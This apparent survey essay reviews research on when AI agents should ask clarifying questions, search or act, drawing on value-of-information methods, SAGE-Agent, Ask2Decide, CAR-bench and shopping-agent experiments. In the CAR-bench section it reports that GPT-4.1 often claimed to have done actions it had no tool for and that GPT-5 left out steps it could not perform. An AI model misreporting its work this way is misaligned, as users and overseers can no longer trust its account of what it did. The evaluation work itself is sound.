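The usual alternative is for the agent to keep asking until its confidence reaches a threshold, such as 90%. Matsnev's agent, which asks when its uncertainty about the request is high, works roughly like this. But confidence doesn't reflect the stakes. Like the shared-action standard, a confidence threshold would make the agent ask even if hotel C were worth 89 to both types. If the user were booking ten nights and every utility were ten times as large, the answer would be worth 200 points instead of 20, but the agent's confidence would be the same.

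A similar problem affects the common approach of choosing the question that reduces uncertainty most, which *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* uses to train agents. An agent that doesn't know whether the user prefers a bath or a shower could learn a good deal by asking, but if all three hotels have both, the answer won't affect the booking. When Nguyen-Hien and colleagues made REVOIR choose questions to gain information instead of to improve its answers, it asked up to nine questions with the Llama model and its answer scores stayed below 0.54 out of 1. The normal version reached 0.55 with fewer than six questions.

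### How well the estimates worked

Dong and colleagues tested their procedure on three kinds of task with two models from 2025, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. In the guessing games, the agent asked yes/no questions to identify one of 100 animals or one of 15 diseases. The reward was 1 for identifying the animal and 10 for the disease. In the flight task, the agent saw a traveller's choices in five earlier rounds and predicted which of three new flights the traveller would prefer. In the shopping task, the researchers removed details such as size and colour from requests to an online shop, and GPT-4o scored how closely the purchase matched the intended product.

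They compared it with agents that asked nothing, asked a fixed number of questions, asked whenever the model judged a question necessary, or asked until the model's stated confidence reached 50%, 70% or 90%. The table gives GPT-4.1's scores after subtracting the penalty for asking questions. For the fixed-number and confidence methods, each column shows the score at the best setting, which a developer could find only by trial and error.

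| | Games, cost 0.01 | Games, cost 0.05 | Flights, cost 0.01 | Flights, cost 0.05 | Shopping, cost 0.01 | Shopping, cost 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No questions | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Model decides | 10.26 | 2.89 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| Best fixed number | 14.40 | 8.30 | 0.32 | 0.22 | 0.59 | 0.51 |
| Best confidence level | 11.49 | 7.84 | 0.22 | 0.17 | 0.60 | 0.53 |
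| Value of information | 14.14 | 9.07 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.52 |

The result was clearest in the flight task, which is closest to the hotel example. With the smaller penalty per question, the value-of-information agent predicted the traveller's choices as well as an agent that always asked four questions, but it asked only 1.5 on average. In the shopping task it did no better than an agent using a well-chosen confidence level, and with the larger penalty it would have done slightly better to ask nothing. In the games with the smaller penalty, the agent that used all its questions did best, which isn't surprising when the penalty for asking is so small.

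Two games show how the stakes affect the number of questions an agent asks. In the animal game, with the penalty for asking set at 0.05, the value-of-information agent stopped after eight questions and correctly guessed an alpaca with only 55% confidence. The agent with a 90% confidence threshold asked nine more questions to reach the same answer. In the medical game, the threshold agent stopped after nine questions and wrongly diagnosed irritable bowel syndrome with 90% confidence, while the value-of-information agent asked thirteen and correctly diagnosed constipation. The researchers chose these games as an illustration, but the results fit the logic of the method, because a correct diagnosis was worth ten times as much as a correct animal.

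Dong and colleagues report that their method matched or beat the best alternative in 18 of 20 conditions, evidently counting small shortfalls as matches. The larger shortfalls came with Gemini when the cost per question was high. At a cost of 0.10, the method scored 0.90 points less than the best alternative in the guessing games, and at 0.20 it scored 0.96 points less than an agent that asked nothing. With accurate estimates, the method should do no worse on average than an agent that never asks, because it can also decline to ask. Gemini probably overestimated how much it would learn from asking. GPT-4.1 seems to have underestimated this with flights. At a cost of 0.05 per question, an agent that believed the cost was 0.01 would have scored 0.28, while the agent that knew the true cost scored 0.25.

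### Questions about tool arguments

*Structured Uncertainty guided Clarification for LLM Agents* (Suri, Mathur and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to tool calls. A booking tool needs arguments such as a hotel, a date and a room type, and its specification often lists the values each argument can take. The paper's SAGE-Agent uses these lists to work out what it doesn't know. If a user says "call Alex from work" and only one of two Alexes in the contacts has a work number, the agent doesn't need to ask which one.

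The language model first proposes several possible tool calls and marks the arguments it can't determine. The agent then gives each call a certainty $\pi(c)$, which is the product of the certainties of its arguments. An argument with a value counts as 1, a missing argument with $k$ possible values counts as $1/k$, and a missing argument with unlimited possible values counts as 0.0001. Next, the model writes candidate questions and notes which arguments each one would settle. The agent scores a question $q$ as

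$$\mathrm{Score}(q) = \mathbb{E}_r\left[\max_c \pi(c \mid q, r)\right] - \max_c \pi(c) - \lambda \sum_{a \in A(q)} n_a$$

The first two terms are the expected value of perfect information, which is how much the answer $r$ should raise the certainty of the best call if the user answers correctly. In the last term, $A(q)$ is the set of arguments that the question covers, $n_a$ is the number of times the agent has already asked about argument $a$, and $\lambda$ is 0.5. The agent asks the question with the highest score, uses the answer to rule out values, and recalculates. It acts when one call is certain enough, when it has used up its questions, or when the best score is less than a tenth of the leading call's certainty.

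For example, a hotel has four room types and optional breakfast, and the user has mentioned neither. Each of the eight possible bookings has a certainty of 0.125. Asking about the room raises the certainty of the best booking to 0.5, a gain of 0.375, while asking about breakfast raises it to 0.25, a gain of 0.125. SAGE-Agent therefore asks about the room first, even if the user doesn't care about the room and insists on breakfast, because the score depends on the number of possible values and not on their utilities. SAGE-Agent also counts only an exact match as success. This suits a bank transfer, which must go to exactly the right account, better than it suits choosing a hotel, where hotel C is a decent second choice for everyone.

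The method also treats the user's effort differently from Dong and colleagues' procedure. It penalizes only repeated questions, so the first question about each argument carries no penalty, though it must still reach a minimum score. In a test on 70 requests of each kind, raising $\lambda$ from 0 to 0.5 cut the number of questions by 18% to 27% and changed the other scores by less than 3%, which suggests that the repeated questions had added little.

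To test the agent, Suri and colleagues built ClarifyBench, a set of requests involving documents, vehicle controls, share trading, travel and computer files, with 92 tools in all. They took tool calls that had worked and hid up to three of the arguments. GPT-4o wrote five versions of a request that left those details out, and a human annotator picked the best one. Other requests are complete, or ask for something impossible. A simulated user answers the agent's questions without volunteering anything else. The main score, coverage, is the share of the required tool calls that the agent makes with the right arguments. With GPT-4o as the underlying model, the results on ambiguous requests were:

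| Method | Coverage | Questions per task |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning agent with a tool for asking questions | 42.9% | 2.68 |
| Active Task Disambiguation, which picks the most informative question | 45.6% | 3.42 |
| ProCOT, which prompts the model to look for ambiguity first | 54.3% | 2.07 |
| Reasoning agent that also sees the tools' specifications | 55.7% | 2.56 |
| SAGE-Agent | 59.7% | 1.39 |

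Showing an ordinary agent the tool specifications raised its coverage by 13 points, and SAGE-Agent's scoring added another four. The almost 50% drop in questions is more impressive. None of the compared agents used a simple confidence threshold to decide when to ask, so the experiment doesn't show how much the scoring improves on that approach. Even when the request was already complete, SAGE-Agent asked an average of 1.08 unnecessary questions, about half as many as the other methods.

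The certainty measure has a more basic weakness, because it counts any argument with a value as fully certain, even if the model guessed the value. If an agent fills in "double room" without evidence, that argument gets a certainty of 1, and the calculation gives the agent no reason to ask about it. The measure depends on the model detecting and marking missing information, which the airline agent failed to do when it treated the meaning of "later" as clear.

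Suri and colleagues also used the certainty as a training signal. They trained two small Qwen models with reinforcement learning, which samples several responses and makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. At each step the model could call a tool, ask a question, decline or answer directly. The reward for choosing the right kind of action was larger for a tool call when the certainty was high, and larger for a question when it was low. On the When2Call test, which measures how often a model chooses the right kind of action, accuracy rose from 36.5% to 65.2% for the 3-billion-parameter model and from 36.7% to 62.9% for the 7-billion-parameter model. Ordinary rewards without the certainty weighting produced a good part of this gain, raising accuracy to 55.0% and 45.1%.

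Those figures come from asking the models directly what to do. When the researchers instead compared the probabilities the models gave each option, both models did slightly worse with certainty weighting than with ordinary rewards, at about 36% against 38%. The training may have changed how the models respond to an open prompt more than it improved their judgement of when information is missing.

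### Do agents ask about what matters?

To ask well, an agent must recognise which missing facts could change its choice. *From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan et al., 2026) tests this with Ask2Decide, a set of 43 planning tasks such as routing deliveries, assigning nurses and scheduling flights. The agent gets a short request and incomplete records. It can question an operator who knows facts missing from the records, such as a truck breakdown that morning or a nurse's lapsed certificate. A language model plays the operator, with reply habits fitted to those of human participants. The operator sends at most 15 messages and answers only questions about specific objects, so asking "any other constraints?" reveals nothing.

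The agent can use an optimization solver to find the best plan for the facts it has. The researchers use one too, to calculate how much each hidden fact matters. They give every plan $x$ a loss $\ell$ between 0 and 1. A plan that cannot be carried out has a loss of 1, and any other plan loses the fraction by which it falls short of the best one, up to 1. If the agent already knows a set $S$ of hidden facts, the regret for not knowing another fact $h$ is

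$$\Delta_h(S) = \min_{x} \max\{\ell(x; \theta_S),\ \ell(x; \theta_{S \cup \{h\}})\}$$

where $\theta_S$ is the planning problem as it looks with only the facts in $S$, and $\theta_{S \cup \{h\}}$ is the same problem with $h$ added. The agent has to choose one plan without knowing which problem it faces, and the regret is the loss it cannot rule out even with the safest plan. If one plan is best in both cases, the regret is zero and there is no point in asking.

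This is minimax regret applied to one fact at a time, and it can differ considerably from the expected value of a question. If hotel C were full, the user could lose up to 50 points at hotel B, the safest one left, but asking would raise the expected utility by only 24 points, from 66 to 90. With C available, both measures happen to be 20.

A fact can be bad news without being worth asking about. In a candy-blending task, glucose syrup costs more than the records show, which lowers the best possible profit from $3,250 to $2,800. The best blend is the same at either price, so not knowing the true price has a regret of zero. The recorded price of maltose is also out of date, but its true price changes the best blend, so not knowing it has a regret of 0.093.

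In another task, the agent plans door-to-door rides with two vehicles. According to the records, vehicle 1 must be back at the depot by 11:40, but today it must be back by 10:00. For an agent that knows only the records, the 10:00 deadline has a regret of 0.353. Vehicle 2 must be back by 10:40, which sounds just as important, but knowing this doesn't change the best plan. Tang and colleagues call such a look-alike fact a twin. Of the 235 hidden facts in the test, 95 are twins. An agent that understands its own plan should ask more often about the facts that matter than about their twins.

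The researchers ran four models in two conditions, one with all the hidden facts supplied at the start and one with the facts available only from the operator. The last two columns show how many of the relevant facts and twins the agent had learned before submitting its first plan.

| Model | Loss with all facts | Loss when it must ask | First plans that could not be carried out | Questions per task | Relevant facts learned | Twins learned |
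|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.03 | 0.60 | 58% | 8.2 | 52% | 41% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.06 | 0.80 | 79% | 3.9 | 39% | 32% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.26 | 0.82 | 81% | 5.9 | 43% | 38% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.17 | 0.98 | 98% | 0.6 | 3% | 0% |

GPT-6.1 Sol could solve almost all of the problems when it had the facts, so most of its loss came from facts it failed to learn. It learned only a somewhat larger share of the relevant facts than of the irrelevant ones. The uncertainty ranges for the two shares overlap, and each model attempted each task once, so this preference is not firmly established. The result is similar if we count only facts that the agent specifically asked about, which were 39% of the relevant facts and 27% of their irrelevant twins.

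On 17 of the larger tasks, with many named flights, ships or clients, the preference for relevant facts over their twins disappeared. GPT-6.1 Sol asked more questions, 11.2 per task, but this did not help it find the relevant facts. It learned 37% of them and 39% of the twins.

The agents could revise a rejected plan up to twice, which reduced GPT-6.1 Sol's average loss from 0.60 to 0.42. GLM-5.3 Flash asked almost no questions, yet its average loss fell from 0.98 to 0.62. An agent can learn a lot from a rejection without asking good questions, so the first plan is the better measure of its questioning. The first plan also determines the outcome when a booking can't be cancelled.

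Most of the hidden facts concern the state of the world rather than the user's tastes. Only 9% of them change what the plan should optimize, while the rest change a number, add a rule or make something unavailable. A traveller's wish for quiet is more like the facts in that 9%. The rule against open questions also makes the task harder than many real conversations, since most people would answer "is there anything else I should know?" with at least some of what they know. But a traveller may not realise which details affect the booking, so the agent may still have to ask about them specifically.

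None of the four agents was told to calculate the value of its questions. Tang and colleagues point out that the solver that scores the plans could also rank the questions. An agent could solve the problem with and without a suspected fact, and ask about it only if the plan changes. This would fairly test the value-of-information approach on problems where the models clearly need help.

### Where the numbers come from

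In the experiments, the researchers supplied much of the information required for the calculation. Dong and colleagues decided that a correct diagnosis was worth ten animals, and gave the agent the list of possible diseases. An agent booking a real hotel has to estimate how much worse a noisy room is for this user and draw up its own list of possible preferences.

An overconfident agent undervalues questions, which can stop it from asking when it most needs to. Suppose the hotel agent is 95% sure that price matters most, when the evidence justifies only 60%. It calculates that booking hotel A is worth 87 points and that asking first would add only 3, less than the 5-point penalty for asking, so it books A. At 60%, the expected utility of that booking is only 66, while asking first would have given 85 after the penalty.

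It therefore matters whether the model's stated probabilities are calibrated, meaning that events it rates 80% likely happen about 80% of the time. Dong and colleagues checked how often each model's top guess was right at each level of confidence. The models were reasonably well calibrated about animals but less so about diseases, where a wrong answer does more harm. The check covers only the top guess, but the value of a question depends on the whole distribution, including how the model's probabilities would change after each answer.

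Some evidence from programming is more encouraging. *Ask or Assume* (2026) reports that a system of several coding agents asked few questions on simple tasks and more on complex ones, and describes the system's uncertainty as well calibrated. Asking more on harder tasks is a good sign, but an agent that does so can still misjudge how much a particular answer would help.

Rough estimates can still be useful. In REVOIR, a method from Nguyen-Hien and colleagues, the language model itself guesses the user's wishes, imagines the replies and judges the results. They tested it in a simulated kitchen, where the agent cooks for users with hidden preferences such as non-dairy milk. Given examples of other users, REVOIR satisfied 56% of new users' preferences. A model trained specifically to ask good questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. The comparison put REVOIR at a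 disadvantage, because it had to ask all its questions before it started cooking, while the other agents could ask as they went along.

### Looking only one question ahead

All of these methods value a question as if the agent would act immediately after getting the answer. This keeps the calculation manageable, but it can undervalue questions that are useful only in combination.

In the two-vehicle task, for example, the records omit a rule that no passenger may ride for more than 25 minutes. The rule has a regret of zero for an agent that knows only the records, because the same plan is best with or without it. Once the agent knows all the other hidden facts, the rule's regret rises to 0.141, while the regret for vehicle 1's early return falls from 0.353 to 0.007. An agent that ranked its questions only once, at the start, would put the question about vehicle 1 first and never ask about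 the ride limit.

Recalculating after each answer, as Dong and colleagues' procedure does, can correct this if the agent has a reason to keep asking. It fails when no single question looks worthwhile at the start. Suppose hotel C is worth 70 to everyone, and hotel D, outside town, has a car park that closes at ten in the evening. D is worth 90 to a user who is driving and will arrive before ten, and 20 to anyone else. The agent gives each condition an independent 50% chance of being true. If it learns only that the user is driving, or only that the user will arrive before ten, D's expected utility is 55, so it still books C. Each question is worth nothing on its own, but the two together are worth five points, because a quarter of users would gain 20 by switching to D.

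An agent that considers only the next question books C without asking. If each question subtracts one point, the agent would do better to ask about the car and then, only if the user is driving, about the arrival time. These questions subtract 1.5 points on average, leaving a net gain of 3.5.

The example also contradicts Suri and colleagues' general claim that questions have diminishing returns, meaning that an answer is worth no more after other questions than before them. In the example, the question about arrival is worth nothing at first but becomes valuable once the user says they are driving. This holds even under SAGE-Agent's own measure, which counts only the exact booking. C is the right booking for three users in four, and learning the arrival time alone doesn't raise the agent's chance of being right. After the user says they are driving, learning the arrival time raises that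 chance from one half to certainty.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate covers only the next question, and they call for efficient ways to plan several questions ahead. The number of possible conversations grows quickly with each further question, and each conversation requires more guesses from the language model. Including combined questions among the candidates takes less computation. An agent that looks only one step ahead would ask "Are you driving, and will you arrive before ten?" because it is a single question worth five points.

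## Should the agent search first or ask first?

So far the hotel agent has chosen between asking and booking from a fixed list of hotels and prices. It could also search again, which might make the question unnecessary. Suppose it finds a discount on hotel B that raises B's utility for the price-minded type from 40 to 95. B's utility is still 90 for the type that mainly wants quiet, so B is now the best hotel for both types. Under the shared-action standard, the agent can book it without asking. The value of the question falls from 20 points to zero because neither answer would change the booking.

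The agent doesn't know beforehand whether B has a discount. Suppose the chance is even, checking is free, and a question costs 5 points:

| | B has a discount | B has no discount | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search first | Books B without asking: 93 | Asks, then books A or B: 85 | 89 |
| Ask first | Asks, then books B: 88 | Asks, then books A or B: 85 | 86.5 |

Both orders always lead to the same hotel. The only difference is that an agent that searches first avoids the question half the time, which saves 2.5 points on average. Searching first is better as long as the search deducts less than 4 points. Above that, the agent should ask, skip the discount search, and book the best hotel at the listed prices, which yields 85 points.

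### When the question should come first

An answer can also make a search unnecessary. Suppose the agent hasn't found any hotels yet and needs one search to find cheap ones and another to find quiet ones. Each search subtracts 8 points for fees and waiting time. An agent that asks first runs only the search it needs and ends up with $90 - 5 - 8 = 77$. If it runs both searches and then asks, it gets $90 - 16 - 5 = 69$. If it runs both and doesn't ask, its best choice is hotel C, which gives it $70 - 16 = 54$.

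The agent can sometimes search for the preference itself, because the user may have written it down somewhere. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, use the example of a purchasing manager whose agent needs to know the longest acceptable delivery time. Earlier orders may or may not contain it. Let $p$ be the probability that they do, and $\alpha$ the probability that one pass through the records finds it if it is there. After $k$ failed searches, the chance that the next one succeeds is

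$$q(k) = \frac{p\,\alpha\,(1-\alpha)^k}{1 - p + p\,(1-\alpha)^k}$$

If $p$ and $\alpha$ are both one half, the first search has a 25% chance of success. After one failure the chance drops to 17%, and after two to 10%, because each failure makes it more likely that the records don't contain the answer. Wang and colleagues prove that an agent with nothing else to do can use a two-threshold rule, based on the number of failed searches, to decide whether to search again or ask.

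An agent that does have other work can be better off asking sooner, because the user can reply while it gets on with the rest. It can also keep searching after asking, and withdraw the question if it finds the answer. In the hotel example, suppose interrupting the user accounts for 2 of the 5 points and the effort of answering for the other 3. An agent that asks at once and keeps searching in this way loses 3.5 points on average, compared with 2.5 if it searches first, so asking at once is better only if the time saved is worth more than a point.

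When one person supervises several agents, a question that one agent could have answered itself may delay another agent's question that only the person can answer. Wang and colleagues developed a policy that estimates how much the tasks in each pair would delay each other. In 864 simulated sets of three or four tasks, it cut total costs by an average of 18% to 31% compared with three standard rules for when to ask. Their model assumes that every answer is correct and that the agent knows $p$ and $\alpha$, both of which a real agent would have to guess.

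### Tools that read and tools that act

Searching first is a sensible default only if the search changes nothing. An agent that is unsure which of two read-only tools to use can often use both, but it can't do that with two booking tools.

Kirmayr, Stappen and André (2026), in *CAR-bench*, built this distinction into a test of voice assistants for cars. The assistant has 29 "get" tools that retrieve information, such as routes or calendar entries, and 27 "set" tools that change something, such as the destination or the fan speed. It can make extra get calls without penalty, but it fails the task if it makes a wrong set call, even if it corrects the mistake afterwards. The researchers chose this rule because an unexpected movement in the car could distract the driver.

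Some set calls also require a get call first. For example, under the test's rules, the assistant must check the weather before it opens the sunroof.

The line between reading and acting isn't always clear. A hotel booking with free cancellation is an action, but an agent could use it to hold hotel C while it waits for the user to answer. That guarantees the user a room worth 70 and lets the agent switch to a better one if it is still available. A search may carry a fee or send the user's travel dates to another company.

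### Gaps the agent can close itself

*CAR-bench* has 50 tasks in which something is missing from the user's request. In one of them, a driver asks to change the destination to Paris, and there are several routes. In one version, the driver's stored preferences show that they always want the fastest route, so the assistant should read them and choose it. In the other, no stored preference determines the route, so the assistant has to describe the options and ask. The opening request is the same in both versions, so the assistant has to check the stored preferences before it can tell whether it needs to ask.

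Under its instructions, the assistant must look up everything it can before it asks the driver. The assistant fails if it acts too soon and leaves the car in the wrong state, or if it asks for something it could have found itself. This is stricter than the value-of-information approach, in which an unnecessary question lowers the score by a few points. The stricter rule makes more sense for someone who is driving than for someone planning a holiday at home.

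Users can also be the best source of plain facts. In Li and colleagues' labelling instructions for customer-service conversations, a missing order number or postcode counts as uncertainty about the world, even when the agent needs the user to supply it. Preferences, such as the driver's taste in routes, may be in a database. An agent therefore can't work out where to find missing information just from whether it is a fact or a preference.

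The researchers ran each task three times, with the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash simulating the driver. The table gives results for some of the models, all with extended reasoning except GPT-4.1. The last column covers 100 ordinary tasks in which the request is complete.

| Model | Incomplete requests: average success | Solved at least once in three | Solved all three times | Complete requests: solved all three times |
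|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58% | 68% | 46% | 80% |
| GPT-5.2 | 56% | 70% | 42% | 61% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 56% | 66% | 38% | 67% |
| GPT-5 | 46% | 68% | 36% | 66% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% | 62% | 32% | 63% |
| GPT-4.1 | 34% | 46% | 22% | 57% |

GPT-5 solved 18 of the 50 incomplete tasks in all three attempts, 16 in some attempts and 16 in none. If every task had been equally hard for it, a 46% success rate would have produced three successes on only about 10% of the tasks, so its failures were concentrated in particular tasks. On the 16 tasks with mixed results, it could find the right approach but didn't do so reliably, and a driver who makes the same request every morning would notice the inconsistency.

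Kirmayr and colleagues examined the failures of GPT-5 and GPT-4.1 by hand. About 90% of GPT-5's failures on incomplete requests came from moving too early, often by asking the driver or acting on its best guess before it had read everything its tools could provide. In a longer series of five runs per task, the simulated driver's mistakes were the only reason GPT-5 missed a perfect record on 4 of the 50 tasks. All of these models are older than GPT-6 Astra and its contemporaries, so the scores probably understate what current agents can do.

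### When looking costs money

In the car, looking something up is free. *AI shopping agents missed better unit prices when product details were costly* (Nordqvist, 2026) describes an experiment that sometimes charged for it. Davood Wadi and Yu Ma of McGill University built a simulated shop called Tool-Lab and had eight language models choose between coffee products. The models had to request each piece of information separately, including the price and the package weight, and in some sessions each request cost a simulated $10. The instruction either asked clearly for the lowest price per weight or expressed the goal more vaguely. The table shows how often the models chose the product with the lowest unit price, averaged over all eight.

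| Instruction | Free inspection | $10 per inspection |
|---|---|---|
| Specific | 94% | 83% |
| Vague | 89% | 29% |

The charge lowered the rate by 11 points when the instruction was specific and by 60 points when it was vague. With a vague instruction and a charge, the models often didn't request the package weight or the cents in the price. Without the weight, a model can't work out the unit price. Showing dollars and cents in separate fields is artificial, so Wadi and Ma repeated part of the test with the price in a single field. The models could still leave out the weight.

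The 29% may not be a sign of bad judgement, because paying $10 to learn the weight of an ordinary packet of coffee would cost the shopper more than the cheaper packet could save. An agent trying to save its user money should skip the inspection, though explicit orders to find the lowest unit price would give it a reason to pay. The experiment does show that models rely on the wording of a request to decide which facts are worth buying. When the wording is vague, asking the user whether unit price matters could cost less than inspecting every product.

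*Does Rank Still Matter?*, by Wadi and Ma (2026), reports that AI agents search more extensively than human shoppers. But the agents were least likely to inspect products in the middle of the list, so even an agent that searches a lot can miss the best option because of its position.

Telling an agent to search less is a crude way to prevent unnecessary searches. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on tasks ranging from simple arithmetic, which they could do unaided, to questions about invented events, which they could answer only with a tool. By default, the models used tools too much. Llama-3.3-70B, for example, made 1,482 calls on 750 easy tasks. When the prompt described tools as expensive, the models also skipped calls they needed. For each call saved per task, the small model Qwen3-4B lost 17 points of accuracy on easy tasks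 and 42 on hard ones. Llama-3.3-70B lost almost nothing on hard tasks with the same prompt, so the loss depends on the model.

Sun and colleagues also found that a simple classifier could usually predict from a model's internal activations, before it wrote anything, whether it would fail without a tool. When they used this prediction to start the model's reply with a sentence for or against calling the tool, calls fell by 38% and accuracy by 1.7%. This prediction is less useful for an agent booking a hotel, which almost always needs a tool because a model can't supply Thursday's prices without one. The agent needs to predict whether one more search would change its choice.

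When an agent decides whether to search, estimating what the search will add seems to be more useful than estimating its cost. *SearchHorizonBench* (2026) compared rules for deciding when to search, at a fixed price per unit of text processed. A rule that estimated the gain separately for each question scored 2.48 points higher than the best fixed policy. Estimating only the cost added 0.68 points, which could have been chance, and adding cost estimates to the gain estimates made almost no difference.

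Stating the price of each call may still help a model that otherwise ignores it. In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 had a net score 0.154 higher on 200 questions when the prompt gave the price. But some of the gain came from a fix for badly formatted replies, which the earlier runs lacked.

*Paying to Know* (2026) proposes that shops sell verified product data to agents in small amounts. The agent weighs the price of data and the demand on the user's attention together. It buys the most cost-effective fact available, and stops when the next one is worth less than its price or is not worth bothering a person for. An agent could then compare a $10 inspection directly with a question, but only if it could put a price on the question.

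### When the search finds nothing that fits

A search can also show that the request is impossible, as with the New York traveller in *ACCORD* whose budget was below every fare. The agent then has to say so, which models don't always do. In another 90 tasks, *CAR-bench* removed a tool, one of its settings or one of its results, so the assistant couldn't do what the driver asked. Claude Opus 4.6 acknowledged the problem and otherwise followed the rules in all three attempts on only 48% of these tasks, and GPT-5 on 60%. When GPT-4.1 failed, it often claimed to have carried out an action it had no tool for. GPT-5 more often failed to mention a step it couldn't perform, such as the weather check.

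If the tools work but no option meets every constraint, the agent can look for a constraint to relax. *AWARE-US* (Kurmaz, 2026) tests whether a language model can infer from the conversation which constraint the user would mind losing least. The test has 122 requests for a car. Each request fixes four basic features, such as the make and the transmission, and adds two or four constraints, such as a maximum price or a minimum fuel economy. No car in the catalogue fully satisfies any of the requests. Kurmaz gave each constraint a hidden weight, and GPT-5 wrote a short description of a buyer whose priorities matched the weights. The agent questions this simulated buyer, searches the catalogue, drops a constraint if it finds nothing, and recommends a car.

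Kurmaz compared three ways to infer the weights:

- With local weighting, the agent asks about one feature at a time and rates its importance from the wording of that answer alone.
- With global weighting, it waits until the conversation is over and then rates all the constraints together, so that it can take account of trade-offs the buyer mentioned along the way.
- With pairwise ranking, it compares the constraints two at a time, in both orders, and drops the one that wins least often.

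Two other methods ignore the buyer's priorities. A greedy search drops whichever constraint leaves the fewest cars, as long as it leaves at least one. A solver-style method finds the conflicting constraints and makes a change that resolves the conflict. The table gives the results for Qwen3-8B on the tasks where dropping any one constraint would produce a car. A car counts as right only if the agent also dropped the right constraint.

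| Method | Four constraints: right one dropped | Four constraints: right car | Two constraints: right one dropped | Two constraints: right car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local weighting | 55.0% | 47.5% | 63.4% | 58.5% |
| Global weighting | 40.0% | 25.0% | 65.9% | 24.4% |
| Pairwise ranking | 12.5% | 10.0% | 48.8% | 22.0% |
| Greedy search | 12.5% | 12.5% | 48.8% | 48.8% |
| Solver-style | 10.0% | 5.0% | 22.0% | 17.1% |

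An agent that knew all the constraints and dropped one at random would be right 25% of the time with four constraints and 50% with two. Local weighting is well above chance with four constraints, but it was right in only 26 of 41 tasks with two, which is hard to distinguish from chance.

Local weighting's lead also depends on the model. On the tasks with four constraints, Gemma-2-9B found the right car 15% of the time with local weighting and 20% with greedy search. So the abstract's claim that all three methods beat the earlier ones doesn't hold for every model.

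Part of the advantage arose while the agent was gathering constraints, before it had to rank anything. Since every request is impossible, an agent that finds a car without dropping a constraint must have missed or misrecorded one. With four constraints, this happened to Qwen3-8B in 30% of the tasks under pairwise ranking and in none under local weighting. A search can reveal the conflict only if it includes the whole request, so an agent that makes this mistake recommends an unsuitable car without warning the user.

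In another 41 tasks, only one of the four constraints could be dropped to produce a car. It must be the buyer's least important constraint, because dropping that one has to make the intended car available. An agent that had recorded the request correctly could find the intended car by searching the catalogue with each constraint removed in turn, without knowing the buyer's priorities, so these tasks mostly test whether the agent understood the request.

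Kurmaz also trained Qwen3-8B on 80% of the items, first on model answers about the buyer's constraints and then on pairs of right and wrong relaxations. On the remaining 20%, local weighting got the right car in 48% of tasks, up from 36%, and global weighting dropped the right constraint in 56%, up from 40%. The test set appears to have about 25 items, so these gains amount to three and four tasks. The three models tested have only 8 or 9 billion parameters, and larger ones may judge priorities better.

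The test also allows constraints to be dropped but not loosened. A buyer who would pay €500 over the limit may be unwilling to drop it, and the least important constraint isn't always the one the buyer would be most willing to loosen slightly. The buyers' priorities also stay fixed during the conversation, although someone who learns that no car fits might well reconsider.

An agent that guesses right only 55% of the time should ask, if it can, rather than rely on its guess. Suppose the right relaxation earns 80 points, a wrong one earns 50, and asking a question subtracts 5. The agent would average 66.5 points by guessing and 75 by asking. Guessing is better only when it is right more than 83% of the time.

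If the user will confirm the purchase anyway, proposing the guess does slightly better, at 77.75, because only users who disagree have to explain anything. But this works only if the agent tells the user which constraint it dropped. A buyer who sees a car at a good price may not notice that it doesn't have the fuel economy they asked for.

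## What if users do not yet know what they want?

In the hotel example, asking about price and quiet is worth 20 points on the assumption that the traveller already knows which matters more. Research on decision making suggests that people often have no such answer ready. In *Constructive Consumer Choice Processes*, Bettman, Luce and Payne (1998) argue that consumers can process only so much information and often lack well-defined preferences, and that they construct preferences while choosing, using strategies that depend on the task. In *Value Elicitation*, Fischhoff (1991) points out that economists, survey researchers and decision theorists make very different assumptions about which values people already hold, and so run different risks of reading too much or too little into people's answers.

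### When the method changes the answer

*The Construction of Preference* (Slovic, 1995) describes an experiment on the floor of a Las Vegas casino. People first chose between two bets and later named the lowest price at which they would sell each one. The safer bet had 11 chances in 12 of winning 12 chips and one chance in 12 of losing 24. The riskier bet had two chances in 12 of winning 79 chips and ten chances in 12 of losing 5. Both are worth nine chips on average. People chose the two bets about equally often, but 87% of those who chose the safer bet put a higher price on the riskier one.

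Someone with a settled preference between the bets should have favoured the same one both times. Economists who doubted the result repeated the experiment with stronger incentives and still found the reversals. Later researchers eliminated the reversals only in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. Slovic's explanation is that people pay more attention to the amounts of money when they name a price, and more to the odds when they choose. If the same happens with hotels, a traveller may seem more concerned about money when an agent asks "How much extra would you pay for a quiet room?" than when it shows two rooms and asks which they would take.

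Some people's preferences are more settled than others'. *Constructing Stable Preferences* (Hoeffler and Ariely, 1999) compares a first-time parent shopping for a pushchair with one who has already owned a heavy model. The first-time parent doesn't know whether to prefer a heavy pushchair, which may be more stable, or a light one, which may be easier to steer. The experienced parent is sure that light is better and that weight matters most.

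In a study of how preferences settle, 84 students learned about annoying noises that differed in loudness, length and the number of points earned for listening. Some students only read descriptions, some also heard the noises, some chose between pairs in which one noise was plainly worse, and some chose between pairs with a real trade-off. Preferences settled fastest in the last group. Choosing between laboratory noises is very different from choosing a hotel, but the result suggests that an agent can help a newcomer more by showing options with real trade-offs than by listing facts.

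Many elicitation methods instead assume that users already know their preferences. In *Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models*, Montazeralghaem, Boutilier and colleagues (2025) start with a film viewer's complete profile and write questions that would reveal its contents. They then delete the answers one at a time until the profile is empty, and train a model to ask the questions that would restore it, beginning with the broad ones. A simulated viewer looks up each answer in the profile and says "I don't know" if it isn't there, which the researchers take to mean that the viewer has no particular preference. But a new parent who says "I don't know" when asked about a pushchair's weight could later care about it more than any other feature.

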